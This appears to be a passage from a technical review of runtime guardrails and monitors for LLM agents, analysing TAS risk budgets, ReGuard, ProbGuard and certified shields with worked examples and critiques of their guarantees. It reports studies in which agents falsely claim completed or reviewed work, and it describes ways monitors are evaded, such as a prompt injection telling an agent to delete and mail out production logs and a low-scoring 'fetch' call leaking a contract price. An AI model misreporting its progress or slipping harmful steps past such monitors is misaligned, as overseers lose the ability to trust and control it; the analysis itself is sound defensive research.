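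It can still hide one. The weights increase with cost, but over the top 11 samples the largest weight exceeds the smallest by only about 5%, so the result is close to a plain average. If ten of the samples cost 5 and one costs 60, the weighted average is about 10.1, and TAS lets the step through with 11 left. The budget is therefore no cap on the actual total, and the paper has no theorem that bounds either the total or the harm. (The small spread in the weights also makes one result puzzling. With GPT-4o, removing the weighting raised the success rate of direct attacks from 40.35% to 67.5%. Perhaps that comparison changed something else as well.)

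The cost itself comes partly from keyword rules and partly from a model. The rules first sort a call into one of four levels by looking for words such as "read" or "delete" in its name and arguments. They then compute

$$\text{cost} = \text{level} \times \text{operation} \times \text{target} \times \text{private data} + \text{name penalty}$$

The level contributes 0.5, 2, 6 or 12. The operation factor is 0.8 for reading, 1.3 for writing, 1.8 for sending over a network and 2.2 for anything irreversible. An external target multiplies the score by 1.8, and private data multiplies it by up to 2.5. A second model, gpt-5-mini, also rates the step, and TAS combines the two scores.

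Under the rules alone, reading a file adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the file agent's total, and deleting one adds 6 × 2.2 = 13.2. A run that reads 33 files and changes nothing therefore ends with the same total as a run whose only call deletes the sole copy of a signed contract, or one whose only call deletes an empty temporary file. Each run has 6.8 left in the budget, which is too little for another deletion, so a clean-up job would stop after deleting one file. The model's rating might distinguish the contract from the temporary file, but only if something in the arguments or the earlier conversation shows that the contract matters.

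Pan and colleagues tested TAS against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads. On Agent Security Bench, averaged over four models, TAS cut the attack success rate from 76.89% to 45.15% when the instructions were in the user's request (direct attacks) and from 48.60% to 29.73% when they were in a tool's output. Removing the shared budget weakened the defence most. With Llama3-70B, the success rate of direct attacks rose from 43.5% to 87.75%, the same as with no defence. This suggests that Pan and colleagues removed the whole check, in which case the result doesn't show how much a shared budget adds to a fixed limit on each step. The LoopHarness experiment with quiet rounds is better evidence on that question because it changed only the carry-over rule.

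On another benchmark, AgentDojo, TAS with GPT-4o missed 3.93% of risky cases and wrongly flagged 36.68% of benign ones. Randomly altering 10% of the risk scores raised attack success by less than half a percentage point, though the paper gives two different baselines, 35.98% in the text and 45.15% in the table. This result is reassuring about random errors, which partly cancel over 200 samples, but not about a rule that gives every deletion the same risk score, because that error is the same in every sample.

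### A margin defined on the world

A total cost score of 13.2 is hard to interpret because the score has no unit. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) bases its measure on outcomes instead. Its failure margin $\ell(s)$ is the distance between the concrete state $s$ and the nearest failure, and it is negative once failure has occurred. For a shopping agent with a $50 limit, a $42 cart has a margin of 8 and a $57 cart has a margin of −7.

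Their guardrail, ReGuard, uses this margin to look ahead. It estimates

$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t)$$

where $z$ is the agent's internal summary of the text it has seen, and $\pi$ is a way of choosing actions. $V(z)$ is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the agent does its best to stay safe from now on. A negative value means that failure has become unavoidable. When ReGuard predicts that a proposed action would lead there, it substitutes a recovery action.

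A remaining budget cannot give this kind of warning. The driving tests compared ReGuard with a monitor trained to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash. That monitor often raised the alarm too late for the car to steer away, and pairing it with a separately trained recovery policy barely helped.

The margin is a property of the world, but ReGuard acts on an estimate of it. A simulator supplies the true margin during training. Afterwards, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 estimates it from text. To connect the estimate to the true margin, the theory assumes a decoder that maps each internal summary to one world state. According to a footnote, a summary may fit several world states, and safety would then require that none of them be a failure. This is the labelling condition again, which the paper sets aside to keep the exposition simple.

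Suppose the budget is $50 and a shopping page shows a total of $48 but leaves out a delivery charge that may be $0 or $6. The final bill could then be $48 or $54. A decoder that returns only $48 calculates the margin as $2, when it may be −$4.

The formula for $V$ has another gap because it averages over possible next observations. If an action leads to a value of +1 with 90% probability and −1 with 10%, the average is +0.8, so the action counts as safe despite a 10% chance of reaching a position from which failure is unavoidable.

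In simulated driving with two obstacles to steer past, ReGuard reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version with direct access to the true state failed in 13.2%, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning failed in 59.4%. So translating the state into text preserved most of the useful information. But ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover. Of the actions after which its recovery attempt failed, it had classified only 56% as unsafe, and the other 44% are missed harm in the sense used here.

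The shopping test provides weaker evidence. ReGuard kept the cart under $50 in 7 of 8 starting conditions, compared with 5 for the small model it was built from and 7 for GPT-4o without special training. With only eight starting conditions, a difference of two could easily be luck.

In a third setting, ReGuard could only give advice to a simulated driver. Its advice reduced the failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4%, but when the driver ignored advice that didn't sound urgent, the rate fell only from 67.8% to 57.1%. Pandya and colleagues claim no formal guarantee and list the need for simulators with reliable outcome signals as a limitation.

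### Unlike harms on one scale

Anyone who adds risks together has to decide how much of one harm equals another. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) assigns each tool a penalty of 0, 1 or 4 when selecting which tools an agent may use. Moving a file gets 1, because someone can move it back, and transferring funds gets 4. If these penalties are added up, moving four files counts as much as one transfer of any amount.

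Mixing probability with severity causes a similar problem. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) uses a rubric that scores an agent's tool calls from 3 (safe) down to 0. Calls that "likely" led to mild harm score 1, and so do calls that "possibly" led to severe harm. If "likely" means 80% and "possibly" means 20%, the two have the same expected harm only when severe harm is exactly four times as bad as mild harm. That ratio seems too low if the mild harm is a misfiled email and the severe harm is a wiped database, and an average score over many runs doesn't show which of the two occurred.

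Adding also assumes that each step contributes the same amount whatever else happens. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* acknowledges that its penalties do not capture how a tool that is harmless alone may be dangerous in combination with others. The TAS rules have the same weakness. For example, an agent could read the signed contract, which uses 0.4 points, and then leak the contract price by fetching an outside web address with the price written into it. "Fetch" is on the list of safe words, so even with the factors for network use and an external target, the second call uses only 0.5 × 1.8 × 1.8 = 1.62 points. The leak uses about 2 of the 20 points, less than reading six files would, so the total does not mark this run as unusual.

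Harms can be combined by taking the smallest margin instead of a sum. ReGuard's driving margin is the smallest of the distances to the obstacles and road boundaries, so a wide gap on the left cannot make up for a crash on the right. Harms with different units can be handled the same way, each with its own margin in dollars, files or people affected. The minimum is negative exactly when at least one limit has been broken, so no exchange rate between units is needed to detect a violation. Designers still have to choose every limit, and combinations such as "has read confidential data and can write to the internet" need their own variable.

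### Progress reported and progress made

Progress is the variable that systems most often take from the agent's own reports, though it looks like the least controversial of the three. A wrong value can do damage when an irreversible action depends on it. For example, if a company wipes its old database once an agent reports that it has copied all the records to a new one, any records the agent skipped are lost.

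False reports of this kind are common. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files. A count of files opened, taken from the log, would have revealed the omission. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims with the database behind a set of simulated phone apps. Agents that explicitly signal completion claimed success in 75.8% of their failures.

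Agents both overstate and understate their progress. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) had agents in a simulated telecom help desk label each message with the current stage of the task, and compared the labels with the actual state of the system. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 87% of the time before acting and after finishing, but only 5.8% to 11.5% of the time in between. Most of the wrong labels named a stage that the agent had already passed. Once formatting that the strict scorer rejected was removed, GPT-6 Astra was right every time in mid-task but only 48.1% of the time at the end.

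Reporting too little progress often only wastes time, but software that relies on such a report may repeat a step, and if the step is a payment, someone pays twice. Reporting too much progress ends the job early. In one run, the agent declared the task complete although the customer's connection measured 27.5 megabits per second against a required 200. Wang and colleagues advise against using such reports alone to decide whether an agent continues.

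LoopHarness instead measures progress from execution records, counting certain work items as progress once they have run successfully. A counter tracks irreversible actions that bring no progress, but it stops the agent only if the risk score is also at least half its halting threshold. An agent whose risk score stays below that level can therefore keep doing useless work until another limit stops it. Execution records may also overstate progress. In one test, LoopHarness completed every item in every attack-free episode, but an item counted as completed if the safeguards had not blocked it, so the result doesn't measure the quality of the work.

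Checking individual actions also doesn't show whether the task is complete, because a robot can succeed at every grasp and still leave the object in the wrong place. *RUIBench* (2026) tested coding agents that control simulated robots. Claude Code claimed completion at the end of 82.1% of its failed episodes, and Codex did so in 70.9%. In one comparison, telling the agent which actions had failed lowered the share of failed episodes that ended in such a claim only from 87.5% to 81.2%.

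Measuring the result works better where measurement is possible. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents designed mechanical parts, and the property that mattered could be measured from the design file. In 22 of 156 attempts, the agent claimed to have finished and the part looked valid but failed at least one check. When the agents had to measure the part before claiming anything, the number fell to 5.

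A progress variable needs a source that can observe what it is supposed to measure. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) tested an agent that repeatedly revised a product for simulated users whose reactions it could not see directly. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them the measured result stayed the same or got worse. A second model, which judged the work from the transcript and the product, also missed many of these failures. It made no such errors on a task where success was visible in the product itself. This was a small pilot with one agent, and Park and Choi call it preliminary, but it fits the other results.

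## Estimating the chance of harm from logged behaviour

Running totals and progress counts describe what an agent has already done, while ProbGuard estimates what will happen next. It builds a small probability model from logs of earlier runs, computes the chance that the current run will enter an unsafe state, and intervenes if that chance is too high. Wang, Sun, Poskitt and Wei (2025) first described the system in *Pro2Guard* and renamed it ProbGuard in a revised version for ASE 2026, a software engineering conference.

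### From a safety rule to a probability

One of the paper's examples is a household robot that must not run a microwave with a fork inside. The rule involves two facts, so the abstraction has two predicates, "the fork is in the microwave" and "the microwave is on". Each moment of a logged run becomes a pair of truth values. The four possible pairs are states, and the one in which both predicates are true is unsafe. A fifth state marks the end of the task.

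The monitor can recognise the unsafe state because the predicates come from the rule. Predicting that state may require facts the rule doesn't mention, such as whether the robot is holding the fork.

The program then counts how often each state follows each other state in the logs. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of logged steps from state $i$ to state $j$, and $n_i$ the number of all logged steps from $i$. The estimated probability of a step from $i$ to $j$ is

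$$\hat P_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij} + \alpha}{n_i + \alpha k_i}$$

where $k_i$ is the number of states that can follow $i$ and $\alpha$ is a small positive constant. This adjustment, known as Laplace smoothing, keeps the model from treating a step as impossible just because the logs lack it. For example, if three states can follow $i$ and none of 30 logged steps leads to the unsafe one, then $\alpha = 1$ gives that step a probability of 1/33, or about 3%. After 3,000 such steps the figure drops to about 0.03%.

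The designer decides which steps are possible, and the counting program skips any logged step that the designer has ruled out. For example, the designer might rule out the microwave starting while the robot is elsewhere. If a person in the house switches it on in half of the logged runs, the model still gives that step a probability of zero. This violates the transition condition, and more logs cannot fix it.

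The finished model is a discrete-time Markov chain: a finite set of states with a fixed probability for each step between them. It leaves out the agent's actions, so it describes only the logged behaviour of one agent on one mix of tasks, whereas the bound by Baheri and Wei covers any controller used with their shield. A new LLM or a new mix of tasks requires new logs.

To get from single steps to a forecast, let $x_i$ be the chance of ever reaching the unsafe state from state $i$. It is 1 in the unsafe state and 0 at the end of the task. Everywhere else

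$$x_i = \sum_j \hat P_{ij}\, x_j$$

and a program can solve these equations together. Take the state with the fork inside and the microwave off. If the robot has a 17% chance of switching the microwave on at each step, a 33% chance of ending the task and a 50% chance of changing nothing, then $x = 0.17 + 0.5x$, so $x = 0.34$. Those step probabilities are invented, but 0.34 is also the value that Wang and Sun report for this state. At the start of the run, their chain puts the risk at 0.04. The corresponding chances of staying safe are 0.66 and 0.96.

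With a 5% risk limit, the robot may start work. Once it puts the fork into the microwave, the estimated risk rises to 34%, and ProbGuard intervenes two steps before the unsafe state. ProbGuard can halt the run, ask a person, or re-prompt the LLM with an explanation of the risk. Since the chain stays fixed during a run, ProbGuard can compute every probability in advance and look it up, which takes 5 to 28 milliseconds per decision.

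In this example, the user asked the robot to heat the fork in the microwave. Neither predicate records the request, so the chain's first estimate is 4% regardless of what the user asks.

### What the guarantee compares

ProbGuard's statistical guarantee is of a type called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The forecast may be off by at most $\varepsilon$, and $\delta$ again limits the chance that misleading logs cause a larger error:

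$$\Pr\big(\,|\mathbb{P}_{M}(\varphi) - \mathbb{P}_{\hat M}(\varphi)| > \varepsilon\,\big) \le \delta$$

Here $\varphi$ is an event such as "the run eventually reaches the unsafe state", $\hat M$ is the learned chain, and $M$ is the Markov chain that the 2025 version calls the ground truth. The proof in the 2026 version assumes that $M$ is the unknown chain governing the agent's behaviour and that $M$ has exactly the same states as $\hat M$.

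For the microwave, the "truth" consists of five states and the probabilities of moving between them. It includes no other metal objects and no people. With enough logs, the learned probabilities come close to the true ones, provided that the agent's behaviour follows a five-state chain.

Even within this setting, accurate step probabilities don't ensure an accurate forecast. *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains* (Bazille, Genest and colleagues, 2020) points out that it is unclear what bounds on single steps imply for the behaviour of the whole system, and derives bounds on that behaviour directly. One problem is that small errors per step can grow over long runs. If each step carries a 0.1% chance of harm and a 0.9% chance of ending the run without harm, the overall chance of harm is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9), or 10%. If the chance of harm per step is really 0.2%, the overall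 chance is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%, so an error of 0.1 percentage points per step produces an error of about 8 points overall.

ProbGuard's proof uses the result by Bazille and colleagues to control this growth. A number $B$, computed from the learned chain, limits how much the largest error in any step can affect the forecast:

$$|\mathbb{P}_{M}(\varphi) - \mathbb{P}_{\hat M}(\varphi)| \le B \cdot \max_{s,t} |P(s,t) - \hat P(s,t)|$$

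To keep the forecast within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, every step probability has to be within $\varepsilon/B$ of its true value. The number of observations needed grows at least as fast as $B^2$, so a chain in which small errors build up needs far more data than one with the same number of states but short runs.

### Thirty traces

Wang and Sun used 30 traces per task in their experiments. By their own analysis, they needed 530 to 100,000 in the household tests (for a guarantee that holds uniformly over the model) and 185 to 1,016 in the driving tests. The theorem therefore doesn't certify the monitors they tested. Those monitors may still work well, but the evidence for that is their test results.

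The lower driving figure matches a standard calculation, which *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) sets out for whole runs. Each run is treated like the toss of a biased coin that lands on "safe" or "unsafe". To estimate the bias within $\varepsilon$ at confidence $1-\delta$, it is enough to observe

$$C \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

runs. An error of 0.1 at 95% confidence requires 185 runs. Turned round, the formula gives an error of about 0.25 for 30 runs, so an observed rate of 10% would be compatible with anything up to 35%.

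Counting whole runs this way doesn't require a Markov chain, but the runs must be independent and resemble future ones. The count gives only one number for the whole run, and an operator also wants to know how the risk changes once the fork is in the microwave. Estimating that change requires either many logged runs that pass through the same situation or a model that links the situations, which adds assumptions.

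One of these involves time, because "the run eventually reaches the unsafe state" has no deadline, and any finite log could end just before the run gets there. *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (2022) cites an argument that nobody can analyse such properties from samples without some prior knowledge of the system. That knowledge is often a lower limit on the probability of any step that can occur. ProbGuard relies on the designer's list of possible steps, so its guarantee depends on the designer's judgement as well as on the logs.

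### An error that more data does not reduce

Having too few traces causes sampling error, which shrinks as the logs grow. A missing predicate causes an error that more logs do not remove. For example, suppose a robot heats pans on a stove, and the unsafe state is a sounding smoke alarm. The alarm goes off in 38% of runs with oil in the pan and in 2% of runs without. Half of the logged runs involve oil, but no predicate records it. As the logs grow, the estimated risk at the start of a run settles at 20%, with or without oil.

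| Logged runs | Sampling error at 95% confidence | Error for a pan with oil if the estimate is exactly 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | up to 25 points | 18 points |
| 185 | up to 10 points | 18 points |
| 18,445 | up to 1 point | 18 points |

If the operator's limit is 25%, the monitor lets the robot heat oil every time, even though the true risk is 38%. The statistical bound still holds, because 20% is the correct average for the logged mix. If the owner moves the robot to a restaurant where every pan contains oil, 20% is no longer the correct average.

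Wang and Sun acknowledge that their PAC guarantees do not account for a model that is wrong because its abstraction is inadequate. They add that a coarse abstraction may miss delayed effects or dependence on earlier history and so bias the risk estimates. Statistical tests can detect some of this dependence. Wang and Sun hope to find better predicates automatically, partly by looking at where the model's predictions fail.

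Adding the predicate "there is oil in the pan" would solve this problem. The monitor would then keep separate estimates, near 38% with oil and 2% without, and stop the robot only when there is oil. But every new predicate can double the number of states, which leaves fewer logged runs for each. Of 30 runs, about 15 would involve oil, and the sampling error for those would rise from 25 percentage points to about 35. A designer with few logs may reasonably leave out a predicate that matters only a little. The PAC bound can't guide that decision because it measures only the sampling error, not the error from leaving out a predicate.

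### Fewer unsafe runs in a simulated household

In the household tests, an LLM agent controlled a simulated robot, with hazards such as metal objects in a microwave. Without a monitor, 40.63% of runs entered an unsafe state and 59.38% completed the task. When ProbGuard halted every run whose estimated risk exceeded 10%, these figures fell to 2.60% and 10.42%. When it re-prompted the LLM at the same threshold, 14.07% of runs entered an unsafe state and 47.74% completed the task.

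Halting runs lowers the unsafe rate even if the monitor cannot distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones. A useful comparison is therefore a program that stops a random share of runs at the start, which would reduce the unsafe rate and the completion rate in the same proportion. The last column below gives the unsafe rate this program would have at the monitor's completion rate.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Unsafe runs with random halting |
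|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% | – |
| Halt above 10% risk | 2.60% | 10.42% | 7.1% |
| Halt above 50% risk | 21.35% | 41.14% | 28.1% |
| Halt above 70% risk | 29.17% | 48.96% | 33.5% |
| Re-prompt above 10% risk | 14.07% | 47.74% | 32.7% |

ProbGuard does better than random halting in every row, so its estimates do help predict which runs will go wrong. But at the 10% threshold, random halting would produce about 88% of the reduction from 40.63% to 2.60%. The re-prompting result is more impressive because the agent still completed most tasks. However, a general reminder to be careful might explain part of the gain, so the result would be stronger with a control in which the LLM received the same warning at random moments.

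AgentSpec, the same group's earlier rule-based system, makes no forecasts. In the 2025 comparison, it cut unsafe runs to 19.79%, with 59.38% of tasks completed. With re-prompting by ProbGuard, the rate of unsafe runs was 5.7 percentage points lower than AgentSpec's, but the completion rate was also 11.6 points lower. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the hazard. The comparison also depends on which rules AgentSpec had. In earlier tests, Wang and colleagues reported that it eliminated all hazardous actions in ten categories of household task.

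All these percentages use the same definition of "unsafe". Wang and Sun define unsafe states with predicates over the attributes of objects. ProbGuard forecasts those states, and a run counts as unsafe if it enters one. Wang and Sun describe no separate judge of harm, such as a person who inspects the kitchen afterwards. The fall from 40.63% to 2.60% therefore means that a simulated robot less often entered the states that ProbGuard was built to predict.

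That may well go along with less harm, since a fork in a running microwave is a real fire risk. But the test could not have detected cases where the robot follows the rule and still causes harm. If the rule mentions only forks and the robot microwaves a dish covered in foil, the monitor flags nothing and the score is unaffected.

Halting can also leave a hazard behind. In the microwave example, ProbGuard intervenes just after the robot puts the fork inside. If it halts the robot, the fork stays there, and the next person to use the microwave may not notice it. The run counts as safe because it ended with the microwave off. Wang and Sun describe a better outcome, in which the robot takes the fork out, but they state that their interventions do not guarantee safe behaviour afterwards. They also note that an intervention changes how the agent behaves, so a chain learned from unmonitored runs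 may no longer describe the agent's behaviour.

### Early warnings on the road

The driving tests replayed seven simulated scenarios, five in which the car might break a traffic law and two in which it might collide. In the 2025 version, ProbGuard predicted the violation in all seven when set to warn at an estimated risk above 30%, between 0.77 and 38.66 seconds ahead. At 50%, it still predicted all seven, but one warning came only 0.01 seconds before the violation. At 70%, it predicted only one, 0.35 seconds ahead.

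Long warning times are useful only if the monitor doesn't also give warnings on safe drives. The 2026 version reports false-alarm rates of 0%, 75% and 100% at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. These thresholds appear to be minimum probabilities of staying safe, since raising a limit on risk should make warnings rarer. If so, a threshold of 0.7 triggers a warning at 30% risk, and the setting with the longest warning times has a false-alarm rate of 100%.

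The published estimates for one of the collision scenarios suggest why. With no pedestrian or priority vehicle ahead, the chain put the chance of an eventual collision at 41.58% for a moving car and 47.15% for an almost stationary one. With a priority vehicle ahead of the moving car, the estimate was 56.78%. All three estimates are above 30%, so a monitor with that limit warns in all of these states. The 23.87 seconds of notice it gave in this scenario may therefore be only the time from the start of the recording to the crash. With a 50% limit, the monitor warns only in the state with a priority vehicle ahead, and the notice falls to 1.76 seconds.

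These estimates are also high because Wang and Sun used scenarios in which earlier work had found violations. Crashes and offences are much more common in those scenarios than in ordinary traffic, so a chain learned from them would greatly overstate the danger of a normal drive, even with unlimited data.

In the driving tests, as in the household tests, the recorded violation is a predicate in the abstract state. At each moment, a program checks the previous 100 time frames for a breach of the traffic law and sets the predicate to true if it finds one. The tests measured how early ProbGuard could predict that the predicate would become true, but not whether a warning would have helped the car avoid the violation.

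## What is lost when different histories share one abstract state

ProbGuard gives the same forecast to any two runs in the same abstract state, however they got there. It relies on the Markov assumption that the next abstract state depends only on the current one and the action. Wang, Sun, Poskitt and Wei name this assumption as a primary threat to ProbGuard's estimates. Baheri and Wei's certificate for tool-using agents also depends on it, but they calculate how large an effect a violation can have.

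### From transcripts to a worst-case bound

An engineer first chooses the predicates that the abstraction map computes from the transcript. Four predicates give 16 abstract states. The engineer also lists the types of tool call, including HALT, which hands control to a person and ends the task.

Baheri and Wei then make four assumptions:

- Markov assumption: as defined above, with the transcript as the earlier history.
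- Irreversibility: a run that enters the unsafe set stays there.
- Safe stop: from any state outside the unsafe set, HALT leads to a safe end.
- Controller-independence: the probabilities of the next state don't depend on which agent chose the action.

Controller-independence is plausible for a file system, which deletes a file the same way whichever controller issues the command. It fails if the action type leaves out an argument that matters and no predicate records that argument.

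For each pair of state and action, the engineer writes down a candidate successor set, which lists every abstract state the action could lead to. For example, reading a file may or may not produce the confirmation that the agent needs, so that set has two members. The engineer does not have to know how likely each one is. If in doubt, the engineer should include a successor, because an extra one only loosens the final bound while a missing one invalidates it.

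A program estimates the probabilities from logs by calculating, for each pair, how often each successor occurred in the first $n_0$ logged outcomes. The engineer must choose $n_0$ before looking at the logs. An agent may stop using a call after it goes badly, so the total number of logged outcomes depends on what those outcomes were, and a formula for a fixed sample size would not apply if the program used all of them.

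Around each estimate the program draws a confidence set. The set contains every distribution over the candidate successors whose absolute differences from the estimate add up to at most

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n_0}\,\ln\frac{(2^k-2)\,R}{\delta}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of candidates, $R$ is the number of state-action pairs to estimate, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that at least one set excludes the true distribution. Suppose half of 4,000 logged reads produced a confirmation. With $k = 2$, $R = 50$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $\beta$ is about 0.062. Raising the probability of one outcome lowers the other by the same amount, so each can shift by at most $\beta/2$, and the chance of confirmation may lie between about 47% and 53%. If the logs contain fewer than $n_0$ outcomes for a pair, its set contains every distribution over the candidates.

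The program then works backwards from harm. Let $\bar V_0$ be 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. For every other state in which the run has not ended,

$$\bar V_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)}\ \max_{q \in C_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'} q(s')\,\bar V_{k-1}(s')$$

where $D(s)$ contains the actions that the shield permits in state $s$, and $C_{s,a}$ is the confidence set. The value $\bar V_k(s)$ is an upper bound on the chance of reaching the unsafe set within $k$ calls. It assumes the most dangerous permitted action at each step, together with the most dangerous probabilities that the logs have not ruled out. No agent behind the shield can do worse, however cleverly it uses its transcript.

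*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that logs of unguarded runs may not be enough to determine how a guarded agent behaves. ProbGuard's interventions raise the same problem. A bound over every possible sequence of permitted actions avoids it because it doesn't require predicting what the agent will propose.

This makes the shield more cautious. Suppose a call never led to harm in 4,000 logged attempts, but the unsafe state is among its candidate successors. The confidence set above still allows a 3% chance of harm. An agent that repeats the call ten times then has a certified risk of about 26%, since $1 - 0.97^{10} \approx 0.26$. With a risk budget of 5%, the shield can rarely permit such a call.

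The program builds the shield by permitting every action, then removing one action in one state at a time until the bound fits the budget. This always succeeds because a shield that permits only HALT has a bound of zero. To avoid such a restrictive shield, the main version of the program gives priority to removals that greatly reduce risk and affect actions a competent agent rarely needs.

Baheri and Wei checked the bound on a 7 × 7 grid with a 3 × 3 unsafe block in the middle, where moves slip 16% of the time. From 12,000 logged episodes, the program certified a risk of at most 7.2%, while the exact worst-case risk was 0.9%. They repeated this with 100 datasets at each of two sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the bound. This is good evidence that the mathematics and the software are right. But the grid satisfies the Markov assumption by construction, so it can't show how often real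 agents satisfy it.

### A hazard that never appears in the logs

The file-system experiment is closer to an agent's work. Its abstract state records whether the agent is in the protected directory, has write access, has confirmation, and has already issued a destructive call. The tools are `read`, `chmod` (which changes permissions), `write`, `delete`, `send` and HALT. The agent must get confirmation and then write to a production file. Calls misfire 12% of the time.

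An agent can cause harm in two ways. It may use `chmod` to get into production before it has confirmation and then write or delete there, or it may delete something elsewhere and then send. Baheri and Wei logged 4,000 episodes of a scripted agent that does neither, so the logs contain no example of harm. They built five shields from these logs and ran an adversarial controller against each.

| Shield | Certified risk | Risk with an adversary | State-action pairs forbidden |
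|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in estimate | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certificate for the logging agent only | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forbid pairs seen fewer than 10 times | none given | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Robust shield | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

The plug-in estimate treats the logged frequencies as exact. Harm never occurred in the logs, so the program certifies zero risk and forbids nothing. The adversary then causes harm on all 200 random seeds. The robust shield assumes the worst case for calls that the logs don't cover, and blocks about 4 of the 96 state-action pairs. A competent agent completes the task 99% of the time with any of the five shields.

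The robust shield then ran with seven controllers, made up of the scripted agent and three small Qwen2.5 language models, with each model run at two randomness settings. In 39 of each controller's 150 episodes, the first file it read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. None of the 1,050 episodes with the shield was unsafe, while the share of unsafe episodes without it ranged from zero to 84.7% across controllers.

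At the lower randomness setting, the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, was unsafe only when attacked, but 31 of the 39 attacks succeeded. The shield blocked the 39 injected deletions and nothing else, and the model's success rate stayed at 55.3%. The shield raised the 3-billion-parameter model's success rate from 3.3% to 38.7%. That model tended to change permissions before asking for confirmation, and when the shield blocked the change, it often went back and asked.

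The experiment scores all these outcomes using the model's own predicates. An episode counts as unsafe if the abstract state enters the unsafe set, and as successful if the agent writes to production after confirmation. The language models replied with only the name of a tool, so the experiment could not detect a write that put the wrong data into the right file. Ray states this limit for guardrails generally, using "certified" to mean certified relative to fixed predicates or under stated statistical assumptions, "not universal semantic safety".

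### What forgotten history can cost

If the sandbox's designer had left out the confirmation predicate, a transcript where the user approved the change would share an abstract state with one where the user did not, even though writing to production is authorised in the first and harmful in the second. Because the logged agent always obtains confirmation before writing, a reader of the logs could conclude that writing is harmless in both.

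Baheri and Wei measure such dependence with a number $\eta$, which limits how much the probabilities of the next state can differ between any two histories that share an abstract state and are followed by the same action. The difference is the sum, over all possible next states, of the absolute differences in probability. If a call leads to harm with a probability of 5% after one history and 1% after another, and otherwise changes nothing, the sum is 0.04 for harm plus 0.04 for no change, or 0.08.

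The bound on the damage follows in two steps. A sum of $\eta$ means that the choice of history can shift at most $\eta/2$ of the probability from one outcome to another. The most damaging shift goes from a state with value 0 to one with value 1, so it raises the risk by at most $\eta/2$. This can happen at each of the $T$ calls, which gives

$$V_T^{\pi}(s_0)\ \le\ \bar V_T(s_0) + \frac{T\eta}{2}$$

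for every controller $\pi$ that obeys the shield. The left side is the true chance of reaching the unsafe set.

In the sandbox, $T$ is 10 and the measured difference is 0.08, so the extra term is 10 × 0.08 / 2 = 0.40, eight times the risk budget of 0.05. On the grid, $T$ is 16 and the measured difference is 0.14, so the term is 1.12, which makes the bound uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

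The extra term stays within the 0.05 budget over ten calls only if $\eta$ is 0.01 or less. This is hard to establish from logs because, by the formula for $\beta$, estimating a single two-outcome distribution to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes about 74,000 observations, and the comparison requires that precision for each history.

The 0.40 is an upper bound. An environment can come close to it only if the worst history at every step leads the agent straight to harm. If each of ten calls carried an extra 4% chance of harm, the total would be $1 - 0.96^{10}$, or about 34%. In most environments the added risk is lower, and some differences between histories have nothing to do with harm.

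The measured differences are also indistinguishable from noise. Baheri and Wei recalculated them after randomly shuffling the history labels, which destroys any real dependence on history. The 95th percentile of the shuffled values was 0.20 in the sandbox and 0.17 on the grid, above the measured 0.08 and 0.14. On the grid the true $\eta$ is zero because the simulator has no memory, yet the formula still gives 1.12 with the noisy measurement.

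But the measurement could also be too low. It compares only histories that differ in the previous abstract state and occur often enough in the logs, while the theorem needs a limit that holds for every reachable history. Putting 0.08 into the formula therefore gives only a rough idea of how sensitive the certificate is, not an estimate of the loss or a proven limit on it.

### A minimum error, and when merging is harmless

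Merging histories can also make some prediction error unavoidable. *Active Neural Matter (2026)* proves that if two histories share a state but have different outcome distributions, any prediction based only on that state is wrong about at least one of them by at least half the distance between the distributions. In the smoke-alarm example, the risk is 38% with oil in the pan and 2% without, a gap of 36 percentage points. Any shared estimate must therefore be off by at least 18 points for one kind of run, and the estimate of 20% is off by exactly 18 points for both.

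The minimum error can be large in practice. One experiment in *Active Neural Matter* used SciFact, a collection of scientific claims with evidence for checking them. The abstract state recorded which excerpts a system had received but not their order. Different orders produced output distributions at least 0.75 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, so any prediction from the unordered state has an error of at least 0.375 for one of them. These figures measure how predictable the outputs are from this state, and the paper warns that they are not task error rates.

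A designer can choose which kind of error the monitor makes. With a shared figure of 38%, the monitor never understates the risk, but it raises false alarms whenever the pan contains no oil. With a figure of 2%, it misses most of the danger from oil. Worst-case confidence sets tend to cause false alarms rather than missed danger, if they are wide enough to cover both histories.

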